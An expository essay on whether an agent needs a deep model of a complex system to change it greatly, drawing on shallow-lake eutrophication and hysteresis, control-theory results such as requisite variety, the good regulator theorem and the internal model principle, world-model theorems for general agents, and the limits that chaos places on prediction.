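# Whether an agent can have large effects on complex systems without modelling them in depth

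## What the question asks

People routinely change systems they only partly understand. Farming, industry and trade have remade lakes, forests, the atmosphere and whole economies, often when nobody could have described how they worked. The question of how much an agent must know about a system to have a large effect on it belongs to control theory, ecology and the study of human decisions. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The question has recently become a point of dispute about what a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive task) could do to the world.

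Towns and farms transformed lakes across North America and Europe with no theory of how lakes work, or with a wrong one. In the 1960s algae were taking over these lakes because sewage, detergents and fertiliser were feeding them too many nutrients, a condition biologists call eutrophication. Scientists disagreed about which nutrient was to blame, and many suspected carbon, according to NSERC, the Canadian research council for the natural sciences and engineering. *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes* (Schindler, 1974) still listed phosphorus's role as the first point under debate. Schindler had divided a small Ontario lake at its narrow neck with a vinyl curtain and added nitrogen and carbon to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. Within two months a bloom of algae covered the half with phosphorus, while the other half was unchanged. On the far larger Lake Erie, the damage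 also came before the diagnosis. McGucken's *Lake Erie Rehabilitated* recounts how Canada and the United States identified phosphorus as the main cause after the damage had become notorious, and then cut the inflow.

### Complex systems, feedback and thresholds

No single definition of "complex system" is accepted in every field. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed the proposed definitions and argued that some of the usual features are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) still reports no standard definition, and places such systems between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact in simple and predictable ways, and a roll of dice. As a working definition, a complex system, such as an ecosystem or a market, has many interacting parts, and feedbacks among them make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from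 the parts.

A system has feedback when the result of a change acts back on its cause. Positive feedback amplifies the change. Negative feedback damps it, which stabilises the system. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) points out that negative feedback also makes the system resist intervention. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes how feedbacks can keep a lake either clear or murky. In clear water, plants on the bottom hold down the mud and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear. In murky water, the plants get too little light to grow. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the tiny animals that would otherwise shelter among the plants and graze the algae.

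A threshold is a level of pressure past which feedback moves a system into a different state. A small change can set off a cascade near a threshold, but far from one the surrounding constraints can absorb it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) makes this point about beliefs and customs. The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to the size of the action that caused it, and an even poorer guide to how much the actor knew.

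### Models and their depth

A model is anything, explicit or implicit, that an agent can use to predict the results of its possible actions. A set of equations counts, and so does an angler's feel for a river. If only explicit models counted, the question would be too easy, since many people do skilled things they cannot explain.

A model's depth is how much of the system's causal structure it covers, how far ahead it predicts correctly, and under how many changed conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) develop a version of this idea in the philosophy of science. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, they replace the division between laws and accidents with a continuum, on which a generalization gives deeper explanations the more changes it holds under. Their example of a shallow generalization is a regression that relates plant height to water and fertiliser. They think it explains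 something, but only minimally, and it holds over a narrower range of conditions than a law of physics.

The shallowest model of a lake is a memory that a certain result followed a certain action, for example that the water turned green the summer after the village dug a drain. A dose rule (more phosphorus, more algae) adds a direction and an amount, and works while conditions stay close to those already observed. Unlike the dose rule, a small causal model with a feedback can predict that the lake may clear at a different phosphorus level from the one at which it turned green.

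Detailed simulations of the ecosystem are among the deepest models. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* uses one in which the thresholds are 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. Between them, the simulated lake can be either clear or turbid, depending on its past. *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model* describes a similar exercise for Lake Hinge in Denmark, with 75 phosphorus loads, each run for sixty simulated years from a clear start and for another sixty from a turbid one.

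Whether an agent has a deep model depends on which system is being modelled. A farmer may know a field in detail, including how it responds to fertiliser, and have no model of the lake that the field drains into.

### Disturbance, steering and regulation

"Having a large effect" can mean three things. A disturbance is a large change in any direction. Steering brings a system to a state the agent chose in advance, and regulation keeps it in a chosen state despite outside shocks.

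Disturbing, steering and regulating a system differ in how many of the available actions would succeed. Almost any push that is hard enough will disturb a lake, because every large outcome counts as a success. Most pushes would miss a chosen target, so an agent that steers needs some information about which actions would reach it. An agent that regulates needs such information again for every new shock, early enough to act before the shock takes full effect. Showing that an agent can cause havoc therefore does not show whether it can get what it wants. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a section of Hendrycks's 2024 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, gives a small example. A university campus banned single-use water bottles to reduce plastic waste, but people forgot their refillable bottles and bought more sugary bottled drinks. The ban changed behaviour, but this part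 of the change was an unintended consequence, meaning a result that the actor did not aim at, whether or not anybody could have foreseen it.

The three cannot be ranked neatly by difficulty. Someone can keep a clear lake clear for decades with a crude rule and a wide safety margin, without knowing how to restore it once it has turned cloudy. An agent can also get the information it needs through feedback control, by acting, observing the result and correcting, rather than from a model built beforehand. Without feedback, it would have to follow a fixed plan. Much of the disagreement about how deep a model must be is about how far correction can replace prediction.

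### A lake in one equation

A one-line model makes these differences exact. It goes back to Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, whom the survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021) credits with formally introducing it. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, rescale it so that the units drop out:

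dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from farms and drains, and bx is the phosphorus lost through settling and outflow. The last term is the positive feedback, the phosphorus that returns from the mud. It is tiny when x is small, climbs steeply at intermediate x and levels off at 1, so a is the inflow measured as a fraction of the most that the mud can release.

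The lake is at rest when gains equal losses, that is, when a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). If b = 0.52, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again as x grows. Its turning points, where b = 2x/(1 + x²)², are at x ≈ 0.314 and x ≈ 0.960, which correspond to inflows of a ≈ 0.0735 and a ≈ 0.0196. For any inflow between these two values, the lake has a clear resting state and a turbid one.

Suppose the inflow, a, rises slowly from zero. The phosphorus in the water, x, rises gradually until a reaches 0.0735 and x is about 0.31. Just past that point the lake has no stable clear-water state, and x climbs to about 1.44. Raising the inflow by about 7%, from 0.070 to 0.075, multiplies the phosphorus in the water by six. Reversing that increase barely lowers x, which settles at 1.42. By then the mud supplies about nine times as much phosphorus as the inflow does. The clear state returns only when a falls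 below 0.0196, 73% below the tipping point, and x then drops to about 0.04. Ecologists call this dependence on the direction of change hysteresis.

The farmer who tips the lake needs to know only that fertiliser raises yields. Someone trying to restore the clear water must find out how far the inflow has to fall, and a dose rule is misleading here. Halving the inflow from the tipping point lowers x from 1.44 to 1.22. A straight line through those two results predicts a value of about 1.0 with no inflow at all, so the restorer might reasonably conclude that phosphorus control is useless, even though a further cut would have cleared the lake. Persistent trial and error would succeed without the equation, but it would take patience, because just under the recovery point the model lake clears very slowly. Around x = 0.96, its losses barely exceed its gains.

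Suppose instead that the restorer knows the equation but is unsure of the value of b. Solving the equation for several values of b shows who is harmed more by the uncertainty.

| Loss rate b | Lake tips when inflow passes | Lake recovers when inflow falls below | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.067 | never | no cut is enough |
| 0.52 | 0.0735 | 0.0196 | 73% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
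| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |

Between the top row and the third, b changes by 10%. This moves the tipping point by about a quarter, which a careful farmer could allow for with a safety margin. The same change matters more to the restorer, because a 43% cut in inflow is enough at one value of b and no cut is enough at the other. At b = 0.5 or below, the mud can replace everything the lake loses, even with the inflow at zero. Mäler and colleagues note that only a change in b can then bring the lake back, for instance by releasing certain fish. They also report that estimates of the parameters vary considerably from lake to lake.

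An agent with enough power can do without some of this knowledge. At b = 0.52, a government that stopped the inflow altogether would restore the lake without locating any threshold, but it would sacrifice the farming around the lake.

Researchers dispute how many real lakes behave like the equation. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, count shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for two stable states, but also cite work that finds a linear response to nutrients over several years. Much of the evidence against two stable states comes from Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, who used data on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated data with and without alternative states to see how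 each pattern would change when averaged over more years. The real lakes matched the simulations without alternative states. Among the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algal pigment in single years and 83% in the averages. A few hysteretic lakes could probably still go undetected in such a sample, but it looks doubtful that shallow lakes generally have two stable states.

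In one of Schindler's early experiments, a lake that had been fertilised for two years recovered almost completely in the first year without added phosphorus. When lakes respond in proportion to the phosphorus they receive, someone restoring them needs little more than a rule relating the dose to its effect. The difference between what it takes to damage a system and what it takes to repair it therefore depends on the system.

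Other lakes have recovered far more slowly. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the outside supply of phosphorus by 80%, but according to the Resilience Alliance, phosphorus from the sediment was still keeping the water short of oxygen in 1981. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, says hysteresis delays recovery by 10 to 40 years in some cases, and suspects that people often stopped monitoring lakes before they recovered. He also considers it an error to use experiments that add nutrients to predict the effect of removing them. This is a mistake about depth of modelling, because the experimenter assumes that a good model of how a lake deteriorates also describes how it recovers.

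### Many hands

The lake had no single polluter, and most of the large changes that people attribute to "humanity", including the extinction of species, were also the work of many agents. They acted over centuries, mostly without a common plan, and each had a model of only some local concern. These changes are evidence of what very many agents can do with a great deal of time, but weaker evidence of what one agent could do on purpose in a few years.

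A bad collective result also does not prove that the members were ignorant. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) describes the usual problem, in which each user gains privately from using the lake as a phosphorus sink and each suffers from the total. Mäler and colleagues work it through for b = 0.6, where the lake tips at an inflow of 0.1021. Communities that value both farming and clean water would together choose a total inflow of 0.100, just below the tipping point. If two communities decide separately, each responding as well as it can to the other, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the total is 0.1012 and the lake stays clear. In the other, the total is 0.2108, the lake is turbid, and both communities are much worse off, although neither would gain by changing course alone. Both know the equation perfectly, but they have no way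 to act as one agent, and a deeper model of the lake would not give them one.

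## Theorems on when control requires a model

The two communities on the lake could end up with turbid water despite having a perfect model. An agent can also sometimes get the result it wants with hardly any model. Since the 1950s, engineers and mathematicians have studied when this is possible, but they have proved less than the titles of some of their papers suggest.

### Counting responses

The oldest result is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a regulator can cancel every disturbance only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances.

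A dial with eight positions shows why. A disturbance moves it from 0 by zero to seven notches. A regulator that can turn the dial by any amount can always return it to 0. But suppose it can only leave the dial alone or turn it back four notches. Each response sends the eight possible disturbances to eight different positions, so it can bring only one of them to any given position. With two responses, at most two disturbances can end at the same position, so the eight must end in at least four positions, however much the regulator knows.

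In bits, meaning the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses 1, and the outcomes at least 3 − 1 = 2. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, has the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without any response. A lake well below its tipping point has a lot of buffering, since its water stays clear in both wet and dry years. Buffering also makes the law a much weaker guide to what agents need. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movements. It still copes with a complicated environment, because blind movement is usually enough to find a favourable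 spot.

### Counting information

A regulator with enough responses must still pick the right one, which requires information about the disturbance. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) related his law to a theorem of Claude Shannon's that limits how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later worked out how much control a given amount of information makes possible.

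Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. For equally likely states this is just the logarithm of their number, so a dial that may be in any of eight positions has an entropy of 3 bits. A controller lowers the entropy when it takes a system that could have been anywhere and leaves it somewhere predictable. The limit on a single action is

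ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

The left-hand side is the entropy that a controller with feedback removes. ΔH(blind) is the most entropy any action can remove without observation, and I is the information, in bits, that the controller has gathered about the system's present state.

Suppose the dial from before is now equally likely to be in any of its eight positions, and a controller can turn it by any number of notches. Turning it without observing the position leaves all eight equally likely. If the controller can observe which half of the dial the pointer is in, it can turn the pointer back four notches whenever it is in the upper half, which leaves four possible positions. Each further bit it observes halves the number again. But if the dial also has a reset lever that moves the pointer to 0 from any position, pulling the lever removes all 3 bits of uncertainty without the controller observing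 the dial.

| Available action | Bits observed | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the dial | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Turn the dial | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Turn the dial | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Turn the dial | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pull the reset lever | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Turning the dial is a one-to-one action, since different starting positions lead to different end positions, whereas the lever is many-to-one. Much of what people do to ecosystems is also many-to-one. A poison that kills every fish in a lake leaves it without fish, whatever mixture of species and ages was there before. Similarly, stopping the inflow to the model lake at b = 0.52 leaves the water clear, whatever its starting level.

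Touchette and Lloyd point out that if a controller resets a system, lowering its entropy without observing it, the entropy of the controller and the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The cost to the farmers around the lake is different from this physical effect, but in both cases the agent makes up for missing information with a more drastic action.

A longer paper by the same two physicists, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the blind term in the formula as the most uncertainty that blind action could remove from any starting distribution, including ones more favourable than the actual one. Suppose the dial has two partial levers in place of the reset. One snaps positions 0 to 3 to 0 and leaves 4 to 7 alone. The other snaps 4 to 7 to 0 and moves 0 to 3 up into their places. Pulling either lever blind leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A controller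 that observes one bit, which half the pointer is in, can pull the matching lever and leave none, so it removes two bits more than blind action does. The limit still holds, because a lever pulled blind can remove 2 bits if the pointer starts somewhere in the half that the lever snaps to 0, and 2 + 1 = 3. An agent with powerful actions can therefore gain a lot of control from a small observation.

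Noise reduces the information an observation provides. If a sensor on a two-position dial is wrong one time in ten, a reading carries about 0.53 bits, and a controller that acts on it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. But a controller that acts repeatedly can gather a little information each time. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the limit applies to one action and that physicists have found an analogue for repeated ones. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the same reasoning to turbulent flow along a wall, where actuators reduce drag by opposing the motion that sensors detect.

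This account omits two things. First, a low-entropy state need not be the one the agent wanted. A lake that is certain to be dead has very little entropy, so Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, not the whole of it. Second, the information they count is about the system's present state, but a controller also needs to know what its actions will do. If it reads "5" on the dial, it must know that turning the dial back five notches leads to 0. The limit assumes this knowledge, so it leaves open how deep a model the controller needs in order to use what it observes.

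### The good regulator theorem

A theorem by Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ashby appears to settle whether control requires a model. In the abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they wrote that building a model of a system, which engineers had regarded as optional, is necessary for regulating it. The paper's title became a slogan.

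Conant and Ashby consider a system and a regulator, where the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these, which use no unnecessary randomness, always give the same response to the same state.

A regulator that sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state is not among the best, because it could make its outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. If two responses to a state produce the same outcome, choosing between them at random is unnecessary, and the simplest regulator always uses the same one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

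A controller that always pulls the reset lever satisfies every condition of the theorem, since its outcomes have zero entropy and it uses no randomness. Its "model" of the dial assigns the same response to all eight positions, so it contains no information about the dial. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may be constant, and they do not count a deterministic rule as meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem also doesn't specify which outcome the regulator must make predictable, so a heating system that reliably keeps a house below freezing could qualify as good.

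Most later readers have reached similar verdicts. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* finds the main theorem correct but trivial. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word "every" in the original title is also wrong, because a regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good responses is just as successful but isn't covered by the theorem.

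Wentworth also proposed a repair, giving conditions under which an information bottleneck forces the best minimal regulator to build an internal model of the system. A regulator that can look up the system's state whenever it acts has no reason to keep a model, but one that must pass its information through a narrow channel may need one. Under these conditions, the regulator needs a model because it can carry only limited information, not simply because it regulates well.

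### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stricter result in control engineering in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them.

For example, suppose that without heating, the cold outside would hold a room 10 degrees below its target. A heater that adds 4 degrees of warmth for every degree of shortfall settles where the shortfall is 2 degrees, since 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. The shortfall can never reach zero, because the heater would then give no heat. A heater that keeps increasing its output as long as any shortfall remains does bring it to zero, whether the unheated room would be 5 degrees below target or 15. Engineers call the part that accumulates the output an integrator.

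The integrator is a model of the disturbance only in a very thin sense. Constant cold stays the same over time, and so does the integrator's accumulated output once the shortfall is gone. If the cold rises and falls over the day, an integrator alone leaves a residual error, and perfect cancellation requires a component that can oscillate with a 24-hour period by itself. Neither controller contains anything about walls, windows or weather systems. Each models little beyond how the disturbance changes over time, so it is shallow by the previous section's standard of depth.

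The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. A simple heater that adds 99 degrees of warmth for every degree of shortfall contains no integrator, yet it holds the room within a tenth of a degree of the target. Such a strong reaction can make a system unstable if there are delays, but where it works, approximate regulation needs no internal model of this kind. Virgo and colleagues add that attempts to generalise these theorems often rest on strong assumptions. For example, the version in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) requires a controller that can observe the whole system it controls.

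### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues found a version of the slogan that holds for every good regulator, but it means something different from the original. They start with an agent and an environment that affect each other step by step, and a set of combined states that count as good, for example all states in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of good states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

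Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which its goal is always met. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on at 20 °C and off at 24 °C, with the temperature drifting by up to a degree before the switch takes effect. The room is then between 19 and 24 °C whenever the thermostat is on, and between 20 and 25 °C whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 °C. These beliefs are consistent because, when a new reading arrives and the thermostat changes state, a reasonable person could have reached the new belief from the old belief, the action taken and the reading.

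The proof also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer always attributes the same belief to it, that the door is in an acceptable position and will still be in one at the next step. Most systems that interest biologists fall between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They track their surroundings to some extent and otherwise rely on those surroundings being predictable. Conant and Ashby had concluded that there is no point in designing a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion, and the doorstop seems a sufficient reason to do so. If every successful regulator has a model in this sense, then having one does not indicate how deeply a regulator models its surroundings.

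### Many goals, many steps

All of these results concern an agent that keeps one system in one condition. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals that each take many steps. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine in constant contact with its surroundings could behave intelligently without an internal model. The success of model-free learning, in which an agent learns from reward which actions work without building an explicit predictor of its environment, seemed to support his argument.

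The environment in their proof has a finite set of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and picks one of at least two actions. The probability P of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the term "world model" remains loosely defined. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean an estimate of all these probabilities with bounded error. Anyone who has such an estimate can simulate the environment under any course of action.

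A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and it may allow alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must each have the desired result, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

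The failure rate, d, compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent with d = 0.1 must achieve every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, for example, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The condition restricts only the agent's performance, not how it learned or how it works inside.

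Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of any such agent determines every transition probability in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability P. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals for 100 presses: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. The choice is then repeated with 31 in place of 30, then 32, and so on. The number at which the agent switches goals is close to 100P, so someone who knows nothing about the door can estimate P from the choices alone.

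The proof shows that information about P is present in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The agent need never have represented P as a number. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the proof does not show that the agent uses the information to plan.

Some values of the error limit show how much the theorem demands.

| Depth n | P = 0.5, d = 0.1 | P = 0.5, d = 0.9 | P = 0.001, d = 0.1 |
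|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.0015 |

At depth 10, a fairly reliable agent might contain only a rough model of the environment, in which a 50% chance could be represented as anything from 25% to 75%. At depth 1,000, the model must represent the same chance to within about 2.4 percentage points. Greater depth can also make up for poor reliability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 is under no constraint at depth 10, but it must contain a rather accurate model at depth 1,000.

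The last column matters more for ecosystems. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error is larger than the probability, even at depth 1,000. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still behave as if a rare disaster could not happen. Reducing the error to a tenth of the event's probability would require goals of depth about 220,000.

The theorem requires the agent to do well on every goal, which is a strong condition, and Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, but every agent still failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. A simplified version of the questioning procedure still recovered the transition probabilities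 with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The result is encouraging for the general idea, but the environment was very small, and what large trained networks have learned is a separate empirical question.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The limit becomes useless at n = 1. That could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues treated the case separately. Their second theorem covers agents whose goals must all come true immediately after the first action. It shows that nobody can infer anything about any transition probability from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one.

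A choice between two levers makes this plausible, because the agent needs to know only which lever is better, not by how much. If it wants the light on at the next step and pulls lever A, its choice shows that A is at least as likely to work as B. A's probability of working could still be anything from 0 (if neither lever works) to 1, and so could B's.

By the broad definition in the previous section, even a memory that A does better than B is a model, though about as shallow as a model can be. The agent doesn't need a predictor that someone could run step by step to see where a course of action leads. The farmer who spreads fertiliser because it raises this year's yield is in much the same position.

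### Chance, hidden differences and partial competence

The first theorem assumed an agent that never acts at random and observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. It showed that agents that act at random must also contain a world model, provided that their failure rate is below one half. On a choice between two rival goals, an agent that tosses a coin already achieves at least half the success of the best agent, so a failure rate of one half is consistent with knowing nothing about the environment.

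An outsider can recover a less accurate model from an agent that randomises than from a deterministic one. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, Cifuentes's limit on the error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent under the original theorem. He also reduced the number of goals the agent has to master, which now grows exponentially with depth, while the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially. For these goals the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than before. Requiring fewer goals makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, although the number is still very large.

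Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that faces several environments with different dynamics and, as is often the case outside the laboratory, is not told which one it is in. The agent must infer this from experience and keep what it infers in memory. They prove that if two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, and good performance depends on passing through that state, then a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments when it reaches that state.

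For example, two turbid lakes might have the same amount of phosphorus in the water, but b = 0.55 in one and b = 0.50 in the other. Cutting the inflow can clear only the first, and the second needs something else, such as a release of fish. Anyone who restores both must have detected a difference between the lakes from their history. The theorem also has a quantitative form. If the agent's shortfall in each environment is a tenth of what it would lose by taking the wrong action, adjusted for discounting and for the chance of reaching the state, its memories in the two environments must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

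The farmer, by contrast, does the same thing beside both lakes. Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both for every goal the agent has, however much their dynamics differ. Their theorem does not require the agent to remember such differences. This seems to be the most precise statement available of the recurring idea that what an agent must know depends on what it is trying to do.

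An agent can tell environments apart without having a model of each, so even the restorer's memory may hold only a label, such as "the lake that needs fish". Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can decode the local dynamics from an agent's memory if the memory is also good enough to predict how well the agent would do on a rich set of one-step test goals. Competence at the original goals does not guarantee that the memory meets this condition.

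*World Models in Pieces* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent generally cannot be competent at every goal in a world much larger than itself, so the agents worth studying are competent at only some goals. Their behaviour is then proof of an accurate model only for the transitions that those goals test. An agent could have an accurate model of some parts of the world and none of others, like the farmer who models the field but not the lake.

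### What the theorems leave out

None of the quantities in these theorems measures the size of an effect. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, n counts subgoals and the failure rate measures reliability. A clear lake and a dead one are just two states in their setting, and a single action may lead from one to the other. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system, but not how far it can increase it. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs a world model to be competent over a wide range of long goals, but none of these theorems shows that it needs one to have large effects on a system.

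The theorems also mostly don't cover steering towards a single goal. In the environments of Richens and colleagues, every state is reachable from every other, so an agent that acts at random eventually reaches any chosen state. It needs no model, but it may take a very long time. With 20 on/off switches, random flipping takes about a million steps on average to reach a chosen setting, whereas someone who can see the switches needs at most 20. A model becomes valuable when there is a deadline or when the agent can fail permanently. The goals in the proof can be failed permanently, because once the door has opened too many times, no later action can make up for it.

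Real ecosystems can also suffer permanent losses, which the first theorem does not cover because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A turbid lake with b = 0.50 violates this assumption if the agent can change only the inflow, since the lake never becomes clear again. Extinction is an even clearer violation. An agent that wants to avoid such losses probably needs at least as much knowledge as it would in a reversible world, since it cannot learn about them by trial and error. For an agent that does not care about the losses, irreversibility requires no extra knowledge and makes the effects last longer.

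## Chaos, the limits of prediction, and control without long forecasts

Even an agent with a perfect model of a system must start its simulations of possible actions from a measurement of the present state, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in that measurement grow until nobody can predict the system's exact course, however good the model is. This may matter less for control than for forecasting, because a controller that keeps observing and correcting needs to predict only a short way ahead.

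### How errors grow

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyzed a simplified pinball game as part of an argument that chaos limits even a superintelligence. The board is level and frictionless, and it has three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps L of at least 5 cm. The ball keeps its speed when it bounces.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where the surface differs in direction by at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R, and by the time the balls reach the next disk they are at least 2dL/R apart. Here 2L/R = 5, so over N bounces an initial uncertainty d₀ in the ball's position grows to at least

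5ᴺ × d₀

If two balls start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, twelve bounces multiply the gap by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the next disk in the centre, the other would miss it. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball any further, because in quantum mechanics a more precise position comes with a less certain speed.

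Better measurement extends the forecast surprisingly little. A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre loses track of it at the second bounce. Atomic precision, which is ten million times finer, delays this only to the twelfth.

In general, if errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, a forecast stays useful for a time of about

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

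The horizon T therefore grows only logarithmically with precision, as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) also points out.

### Weather forecasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting current errors in the starting conditions by 90% would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts from about 10 days to about 15.

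The returns to precision may be even worse than logarithmic. The atmosphere has motions of many sizes, and errors in the smallest grow fastest and then spread to the larger ones. If removing the errors at one scale gains a day of forecast, removing them at the next smaller scale gains half a day, then a quarter, and so on, the total gain never exceeds two days, however fine the measurements. Meteorologists call this faster growth of smaller errors the "real" butterfly effect.

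Machine-learning weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, beat the best physics-based models on many measures, yet they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute both facts to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained twelve networks of the same design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also compared versions of Pangu-Weather, a full-scale model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version that moves one hour at a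 time did so for only 2.0 days, though flaws peculiar to the hourly version may account for part of the gap.

For large-scale weather, a model that covers less of the causal structure can predict further ahead, but it may do worse under changed conditions. These models are poor at predicting extremes with no precedent in their data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing physics could be one reason.

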